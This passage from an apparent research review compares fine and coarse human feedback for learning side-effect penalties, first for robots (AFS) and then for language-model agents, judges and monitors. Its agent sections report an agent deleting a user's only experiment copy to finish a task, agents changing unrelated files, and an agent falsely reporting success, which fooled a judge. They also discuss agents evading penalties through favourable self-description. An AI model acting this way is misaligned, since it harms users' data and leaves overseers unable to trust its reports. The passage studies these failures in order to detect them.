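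The result depends on the unit of effort. If one unit of C equals 10 seconds and the designer enters effort in seconds instead, the first terms fall to 0.15, 0.15 and 0.08 while the bonuses stay the same. The robot then asks for a demonstration, although the person and the task have not changed. A designer should therefore measure effort on a fixed scale, for example by assigning 1 to the format that takes the least effort.

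V_f can also be low when the robot has learned nothing from the feedback. If the robot predicts that ten moves are harmless and the person approves all ten, the predictions match the feedback exactly, so V_f is zero and the first term is infinite. The formula measures how well the model fits the answers, but a better measure would be how much the answers changed the model. AFS already computes something close to this when it weights the groups, since it compares the feedback with the earlier predictions.

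The algorithm can also waste its budget on formats that people ignore. The bonus depends on answers received, not on requests made, so it stays high for a format that has never produced an answer. If a person gives a demonstration only one time in ten, the robot may need ten requests on average to get its first one. The algorithm subtracts the full cost of each request from the budget, whether or not the person responds.

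INQUIRE, a method by Fitzgerald and colleagues (2022), chooses the type of query with the highest expected information per unit of human effort, as in the example of the four moves. It favours a demonstration when the robot is unsure which move is safe, and a quick approval when a demonstration would add little. To estimate the expected information, the robot has to predict the possible answers, so it needs a model of how people respond.

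### How reliably a person answers in each format

AFS assumes that every answer is immediate and accurate. But someone who can easily recognise a dangerous move may struggle to guide a robot arm through a safe one. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) choose the feedback format according to how well the person can use it.

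In the usual model, a person picks option a with probability proportional to e^(β·Q(a)), where Q(a) is the option's value and β is the person's rationality. The choice is random at β = 0, and as β grows, the person becomes almost certain to pick the best option.

Suppose one of two moves is better by 2 points and the robot has no idea which. At β = 1, the person picks the better move 88% of the time, and the answer carries 0.47 bits. At β = 0.1, those figures fall to 55% and 0.007 bits. If β is 1 for choices on a screen and 0.1 for movements of a heavy arm, the robot would need about 66 movements to get as much information as one choice provides. An estimate of effort alone would not account for this difference.

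One rule can easily include both reliability and effort. The robot could estimate the expected information from an answer, allowing for mistakes, multiply it by the chance of getting an answer, and divide by the time required. A designer would need some questions with known answers to estimate β for each format, which also takes time.

The simulations of AFS don't test what happens when people make mistakes about safety. The simulated person uses the formula above with β = 1 but chooses only among safe actions, and so may demonstrate a slow move but never a harmful one. In a setting where the learner instead receives scores for whole episodes, *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* replaced some of the scores with random ones and found that the policy improved more slowly as the noise increased.

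### Results in simulation

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* compares AFS with several simpler rules in three simulated tasks. One is the vase room. In another, a robot crosses a town where driving over grass does mild harm, or severe harm if the grass has puddles. In the third, a robot pushes a box through hazard zones and can prevent the harm by wrapping the box first, which takes one move.

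The alternatives included asking about random states, always using the format that used the least feedback budget, always using the format the person was most likely to answer, and the method of Ghosal and colleagues. In all three tasks, AFS did about as little harm as the best alternative, or less. The table shows the average cost of completing each task with a feedback budget of 400. Lower is better, and each move adds 1.

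| Robot | Town | Vase room | Box pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Rationality-based method | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| AFS | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Knows the true penalties | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

The paper concludes that AFS reduces harm without substantially affecting task performance. This seems fair for the vase room, where AFS took about as many moves as a robot that knows the true penalties. In the town, AFS took 26% more moves than that robot, and 79% more than one that ignores harm.

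These costs also vary between versions of the work. An earlier version of *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* gives AFS a cost of 49.2 in the town and 63.0 in the vase room. Compared with the robot that knows the penalties, AFS had a slightly lower cost in the town and a higher one in the vase room, the reverse of the later results. One difference between the versions is that the earlier algorithm initially treats unlabelled moves as harmless, while the later one initially gives them random categories. The two sets of results shouldn't be read as precise estimates.

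The extra moves in the town may come from the way AFS records plain rejections. If a person rejects driving over dry grass, the robot stores a penalty of 10 instead of 5 and will take a detour twice as long to avoid it. If the person later grades the same move as mild, the robot has two conflicting labels, even though the person has been consistent. In the earlier version, a combination of plain and graded approvals needed far more answers to learn how severe each harm was, which fits this explanation. Storing a plain rejection as "mild or severe" would avoid the conflict.

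Asking people to choose between two actions creates more false labels, because AFS records the rejected action as severe even if both were harmless. If 1% of actions are harmful, both actions are harmless in 98% of pairs. An "equally safe" button would prevent these false labels.

The earlier version also tested formats one at a time and in pairs. Corrections alone prevented harm with fewer answers than the other formats in all three tasks, but somebody had to watch the robot constantly. Approvals and choices between actions became much more useful when combined with corrections. With a small budget, demonstrations worked better before corrections in box pushing but after them in the vase room. The best order varies by task, and nobody can know it beforehand for a new one, which is a good argument for letting the robot adapt.

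Other work supports combining formats. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* cites earlier methods by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and Bıyık and colleagues (2022) that learn faster by combining demonstrations and comparisons. It also cites *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, by Beierling and colleagues (2025), as evidence that using several kinds of feedback can improve learning further.

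The simulated tasks favoured clustering. In the town and the vase room, the three possible combinations of features correspond exactly to no harm, mild harm and severe harm, so with three clusters AFS can separate the categories before anyone gives a label. But in a real home, a cluster of "small objects on tables" might contain both a plastic cup and an heirloom.

### Thirty people and a robot arm

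In the main test with people, a Kinova robot arm had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid white box to separate bins without hitting obstacles. Hitting a fragile obstacle with the box counted as severe harm. Hitting a fragile obstacle with the toy, or a sturdy one with the box, counted as mild harm.

Thirty people aged 18 to 72 took part in sessions of about an hour. They first answered four practice questions in each of four formats (approvals, corrections, demonstrations and choices between two actions). They rated how much effort each format took and how likely they would be to answer, and AFS used these ratings as C and ψ. Each person then trained the robot in four ways, in varying order. The table gives the average penalty for harm and the average workload on a scale from 1 to 7.

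| Training method | Penalty | Standard error | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFS | 3.83 | 1.21 | 2.34 |
| Rationality-based method | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.64 |
| AFS with demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 | 2.56 |
| AFS with random states | 11.55 | 1.57 | 2.26 |

Choosing the states clearly mattered, since random states led to three times the penalty. The advantage over the rationality-based method is much less certain. That method's standard error of zero means every robot it trained had a penalty of exactly 5, presumably from one mild collision. The average penalty for AFS is only 1.17 lower, about one standard error, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The article treats this difference as confirmation that AFS does less harm, but reports no significance test for the penalties.

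AFS was also less predictable. Its standard error of 1.21 across 30 people implies a standard deviation of about 6.6. Since the average penalty was only 3.83, at least one robot must have had a penalty above 10, more than twice that of any robot trained with the rationality-based method, and many others must have done no harm at all. Someone who owns only one robot might prefer the rationality-based method, which always causes one mild collision.

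The comparison with demonstrations is weaker than it looks because demonstrations had already been less effective than corrections in the simulations. Comparing AFS with a version that used only corrections would have been a harder test of whether switching formats helps.

The workload results don't show that AFS saves effort. The only significant difference between training methods was that AFS with random states felt like less work than the rationality-based method (p = 0.033). The full version of AFS had no significant advantage over any other method, although the article presents the results as support for a lower workload.

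On a seven-point scale, people rated approvals the least work (2.11 on average) and demonstrations the most (2.62). This was the only significant difference between formats (p = 0.026). If C were equal to these ratings, it would be only 24% higher for a demonstration than for an approval. The difference in seconds may well be larger, because a demonstration involves guiding a robot arm and an approval involves clicking "yes" or "no". Without answering times, the study can't show which format teaches the most per minute.

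Participants rated the robot trained with AFS as more competent (7.04 on a nine-point scale) than those trained with random states or only demonstrations (5.88 for both), and about as competent as the one trained with the rationality-based method (6.68). They were less enthusiastic about its questions. On a seven-point agreement scale, they gave AFS 3.79 for asking in formats they preferred and 3.14 for asking about the states they considered important. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so the article's conclusion that people found the questions relevant is hard to accept.

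None of the four formats in the study let participants grade the harm, so the robot couldn't learn that hitting a sturdy obstacle with the box was better than hitting a glass vase.

### Absent owners, open spaces and whole runs

AFS treats the cost of a format and the chance of an answer as constant. But people get tired, and Anand and Saisubramanian note that users may be busy or away. A robot that keeps asking while its owner is at work would use up its budget without getting any labels, even though the unanswered questions took the owner no effort. Counting only answered questions would keep the robot from wasting its budget this way, but it would still need to learn when to ask. A paid laboratory session is a poor test of whether it can, because participants have little reason to ignore a question.

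The method also needs a finite list of states and moves. In the arm study, tape divided the table into cells, and the robot's state already recorded whether an obstacle was fragile. The harm depended on which object the arm carried and whether it met no obstacle, a sturdy one or a fragile one. This gave only six situations, so six accurate graded labels could have covered them all. A robot that had to judge fragility from camera images would need many more labels.

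*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* calls continuous spaces an open problem and notes that trajectory-level feedback is easier to collect there. But every format it tests produces labels for single states or actions. Even for corrections, where a person watches the robot follow its route, AFS learns from individual moves. The results therefore can't show when a robot should ask for feedback on a whole trajectory instead.

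Adding verdicts could save a lot of time. In the group-testing example, judging short segments first and labelling single steps only in the rejected ones took about 48 seconds instead of 200.

AFS would need two changes to use verdicts this way. Its classifier learns from labels on single moves, so it would need a way to learn from a rejected run before anyone has identified the harmful step. AFS would also have to select whole runs instead of individual states. It can pick one square beside a vase and another across the room, but a verdict on a run that includes both squares also covers everything the robot did between them.

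## Does the same trade-off hold for language-model agents?

A person can judge a robot's move by looking at it, but judging a language-model agent, which carries out requests by using a browser, a command line or other software, means reading a log. At each step, the agent receives an observation (such as a screenshot or the output of a command), writes some reasoning and takes an action. The trajectory is the whole sequence, from the request to the final state. Steps also vary more in their effects than a robot's moves do. One click may only scroll a page, while one command can delete a thousand files.

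### Harm in one action and harm in the final state

Some side effects are visible in a single action. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished the project, so the benchmark scored the run as solved. A label on the deletion could have recorded the harm, but only if the annotator knew what the directory contained.

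Other side effects are easier to see in the final state than in individual actions. Suppose an agent orders a book, gets an error message and orders it again. Each action looks reasonable, but the order history shows two books. Some harm doesn't show up in the final state, though. For example, an email to the wrong person leaves no trace in the files on a disk.

Software agents often cause small side effects. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases and left behind unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. Tests of the finished task did not detect these side effects.

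A program can find some of these changes without human help. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) uses fixed rules to label a coding agent's changes as surviving, failed or later undone. But a program that lists the surviving changes can't identify which ones the user would object to.

### Experts judging whole runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on judging side effects. Six experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories from four language models on five web benchmarks, with tasks such as shopping and posting on forums. The experts saw the screenshots, actions and reasoning, then answered yes or no to whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects, and whether it repeated a sequence of actions without making progress.

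On a subset of runs, a second annotator agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time. That figure does not cover side effects, which may be harder to agree on because annotators must judge what an action could lead to.

Lù and colleagues then asked language-model judges the same questions. When the best judge called a run successful, it was right 69.8% of the time. When the best judge for side effects flagged a run, it was right 14.1% of the time. The published results imply that the experts found side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test runs, so flagging every run would have been right 6.5% of the time. The table shows how many runs a person would have to check after each judge's first pass. The numbers of flagged runs are estimates based on the published accuracy figures.

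| Judge | Runs flagged | Side effects found, out of 72 | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with final screenshot | about 230 | 32 | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with text version of final page | about 440 | 40 | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o, with text version of final page | about 860 | 66 | 7.7% |
| Flag everything | 1,106 | 72 | 6.5% |

GPT-4o found nearly all the side effects, but a person checking its flags would still have to read more than three-quarters of the runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would save much more reading, but it missed more than half of the side effects.

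These models are now old. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), three people checked 166 runs that an automatic evaluator had flagged for unintended behaviour by computer-use agents, and by majority vote they confirmed 79.5% of the flags. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the newer runs came from a procedure designed to provoke harm. If harm is more common, a larger share of flags will be right even if the evaluator is no better at recognising it.

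Lù and colleagues only evaluated judges. They suggest side-effect labels could be used to penalise an agent during training, but did not train one that way.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Locating a fault takes people far longer than the 2 seconds assumed for judging a robot's move. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts annotated 184 logs of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. They looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They sometimes had to visit a website themselves to check whether an agent had missed something on it.

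The work took 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. Logs averaged 22 steps, so each step took about 74 seconds. Even so, the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used more detailed labels. Its annotators recorded every error in 148 logs, along with its category, evidence and impact. Annotation took 30 to 40 minutes per log and cost $12.66. Four rounds of checking raised the total to about two hours per log, or roughly 20 minutes for each of the 841 errors. Of these errors, 42% were formatting mistakes or failures to follow instructions, which have little to do with side effects.

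In 2025, models were poor at this work. The best method found the exact step in 14.2% of the logs collected by Zhang, Yin and colleagues. On TRAIL, the best model had a joint accuracy of 11%. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) explains that joint accuracy counts a predicted error only if both its location and its category match a human label.

Newer systems do better on the same logs. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran five existing methods with a newer model and found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of the logs from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* On the larger part of TRAIL, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) improved joint accuracy by 0.19 over the best alternative using GPT-5.6 Sol, but at two to three times the cost.

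The original error is still difficult to locate in longer runs. The 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* average 156 steps, and in half of them at least 48 steps follow the original error. The same five methods found the exact step where the error occurred in 2.8% to 13.2% of these runs, and a new method found it in 24.1%. At 74 seconds per step, a person would need more than three hours to work through a run of average length.

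People also disagree more about where a long run went wrong than about whether it failed. When two annotators labelled the same run in *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 89% to 99% of the time on whether computer-use agents had completed their tasks. The datasets differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that coarse labels are more reliable for task failures.

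Side effects may be easier to locate than the cause of a failure, because an annotator can recognise a risky deletion without working out how it affected later steps. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators agreed exactly on the risk rating of an agent's tool calls 91.5% of the time, but on the helpfulness rating only 49.6% of the time. But if most of the calls were harmless, agreement on risk would be high even if annotators often missed the dangerous ones.

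A model can save human time even if it doesn't find the exact step where an error occurred. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) came within five steps of the human label in 72.8% of runs. An annotator could first read the 11 steps centered on the model's guess, then read the rest only if the error wasn't there.

Accuracy figures need a simple baseline for comparison, however. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that always guessing the last step can score well if the labelled step is usually last. In *RecordRoute* (2026), the model found the exact step 82% of the time on benchmarks left out of training. On runs from unfamiliar agent frameworks, its accuracy was 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% achieved by always choosing the last step.

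Most of this work evaluates how well models find errors, but Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, on human-checked step labels. Scout was better at finding the first mistake in a run than six much larger models, the strongest of which found it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Using Scout to choose among several of an agent's runs raised task success on one benchmark from 81.8% to 90.2%.

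But Scout did not change the agent's policy, and its labels mark task errors rather than side effects. Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error only if it leaves the agent with no way to solve the task. Deleting an experiment to free disk space might not count, because it helps the agent finish. They examined safety separately.

### Safety labels on single actions

Several datasets from 2026 label the safety of individual actions. In *OSGuard* (2026), annotators see the request, the current screen and one proposed action. They decide whether the action advances the task, is a harmless detour or creates a material risk that the task doesn't require. This is a state label much like the ones used for robots, but the annotator also needs to know the request, because deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it.

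*ToolSafe* (2026) grades each tool call as safe, potentially unsafe or significantly unsafe, and provides separate training and test data. *OSGuard* is only for testing. Both are meant for guardrails, which check an agent's actions and can stop harmful ones before they happen.

Labelling one step in a run can be enough. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks only the first hazardous step in an unsafe run. If there is no reliable label for that step, GPT-5.1 suggests one, two people review it independently, and they settle any disagreement. If it's unclear from the log where the hazard began, *DreamGuard* keeps the verdict on the whole run but leaves the run out of tests of how early a guardrail reacts. This seems better than forcing annotators to choose a step, since a wrong choice could teach a learner to penalise a harmless action.

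*StepSafe* (2026) turns trajectory verdicts into step labels. GPT-5.6 Luna marks three points in an unsafe run: the first warning sign, the point where the agent crosses the safety boundary, and the last action at which someone could still prevent the harm. Steps before the warning sign are labelled "continue", steps from there to the boundary are labelled "ask", and later steps are labelled "stop" for as long as the harm is preventable. These labels train a monitor to intervene. Unlike RLSF, which copies a rejection to every step, *StepSafe* treats the early steps of an unsafe run as acceptable.

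A side-effect penalty would change which actions the agent chooses, whereas a guardrail or monitor leaves the agent's policy unchanged. The same labels could train a penalty function, but good results with a guardrail don't show that the penalty would work. An agent trained to avoid one deletion command might find another way to remove the same files, perhaps one that no label covers.

### Step labels and outcome labels in mathematics

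The comparison between fine and coarse labels is clearer in mathematics, where a label can apply to each written step of a solution or only to its final answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) trained language models on grade-school problems. Training on final answers led to about as many correct answers as training on labelled steps, and it required less labelling.

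To get correct reasoning as well as correct answers, Uesato and colleagues needed either step labels or a reward model that behaved as if it had learned from them. In their best results, the share of correct answers that had faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Checking only the outcome would miss these errors, just as it would miss an experiment that an agent deleted while finishing a project.

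In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They trained one reward model on these step labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick one of many solutions to every test problem. The solution picked was correct for 78.2% of problems with the step-trained model and 72.4% with the answer-trained model. The two models had different training data, but step labels also did better in smaller experiments that controlled for this.

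Annotators stopped labelling at the first mistake. This saved time and simplified the comparison, since the step labels on a wrong solution added only the location of its first error. Stopping there makes sense in mathematics, where later steps often depend on the mistake. Agents' task errors also tend to follow one another. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was.

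A language-model agent's side effects may be less closely connected to each other. An agent could delete a file at step 10 and make an unrelated purchase at step 60. An annotator who stopped at the deletion would never label the purchase, so the penalty function would learn nothing about it.

Lightman and colleagues also chose which solutions to label. They favoured those that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because these were sure to contain a mistake that the model had failed to detect. In small experiments that used a large reward model in place of human annotators, they estimated that this active selection made labelling 2.6 times as efficient.

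That selection rule needs an answer key, which side effects don't have. For software agents, a rough substitute would be to select runs that pass the task's tests but change files the request didn't mention. Some of those changes would be harmless, but annotators would see more of the harm that the tests miss.

Coarse labels are also less attractive for side effects because there is no answer key. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so outcome labels need very little human time. To judge side effects, a person may have to read the whole log, and marking the harmful action then takes little extra work.

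### Automatic step labels

Later work in mathematics, such as Math-Shepherd (Wang and colleagues, 2023), generates step labels automatically instead of asking people for them, as Zhang, Yin and colleagues note. A language model completes the solution several times from each step, and the step is scored by how many completions reach the right answer. If 6 of 8 completions succeed from step 3 but only 1 of 8 from step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. Wang and colleagues used these labels to train a reward model, then used it to rank solutions and to help train the models that wrote them.

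The same method could give harmful actions high scores. Clearing the directory made it easier to finish the project, so more completions would succeed after the deletion than before it. To penalise the deletion, the program would have to check each completed run for harm as well as success, and somebody would first have to define harm.

### Models as first annotators

For agent logs, it is more common to have a language model read the run and suggest labels. Failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73 messages and 65,000 tokens, or very roughly 50,000 words. Claude Opus 4.6 proposes where the errors might be, and each proposal is checked by one person, who can move or discard it. But if the model overlooks an error, the annotator may never read that part of the log closely.

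Measuring agreement between people may not reveal this problem. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), which covers more than 63,000 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and two people reviewed each failed run in full. Their agreement was high (0.78 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect), but both had started from the same draft and could easily have missed a harmful deletion that it left out.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) used a better check. Two people labelled the same 100 runs without seeing GPT-5.6 Luna's labels. They gave identical sets of error labels in 97% of runs, and each agreed with the model in 97% or 98%. This is good evidence that the model's labels are reliable for those kinds of error, but not for rare side effects, which might not appear in 100 runs.

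People can also concentrate on runs where models disagree. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two groups of people reviewed all 74 runs on which two language models disagreed, plus 30 on which they agreed. The other 46 runs kept the label both models had given. Reviewing some of the agreements mattered because two models can make the same mistake.

Checking only a label's format doesn't show whether the label is correct. Claude wrote all 96 failure records in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), and every record passed an automatic check of its structure and vocabulary, but a record that listed the wrong step as the cause of the failure would also have passed.

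Fixed rules also have gaps. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), rules based on tool names and file sensitivity labelled 85% of steps, and a language model labelled the rest. The system could detect that an agent had sent an email, but not whether the agent had removed private details from it first.

A human check should therefore include runs that the model did not flag as harmful. In the *AgentRewardBench* results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left about 880 runs unflagged, and 40 of them had side effects. A random sample of 50 unflagged runs would contain about two of these, enough to show that the model misses harm but not to find the other 38. Catching much rarer harm would take a random sample of thousands, as it does with robots.

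Missed harm matters more if the labels train a penalty function than if they are used for evaluation, where a mistake makes one result less accurate. If the model always labeled a kind of harm acceptable, that harm would get no penalty, and the agent could learn to do it more often.

The agent's reasoning can mislead the judge. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim. An agent trained on that judge's labels could avoid a penalty by describing its actions more favourably, without doing any less harm. The judge should therefore see evidence of what changed, such as the order history or the files before and after the run, and label the side effects before it reads the agent's account.
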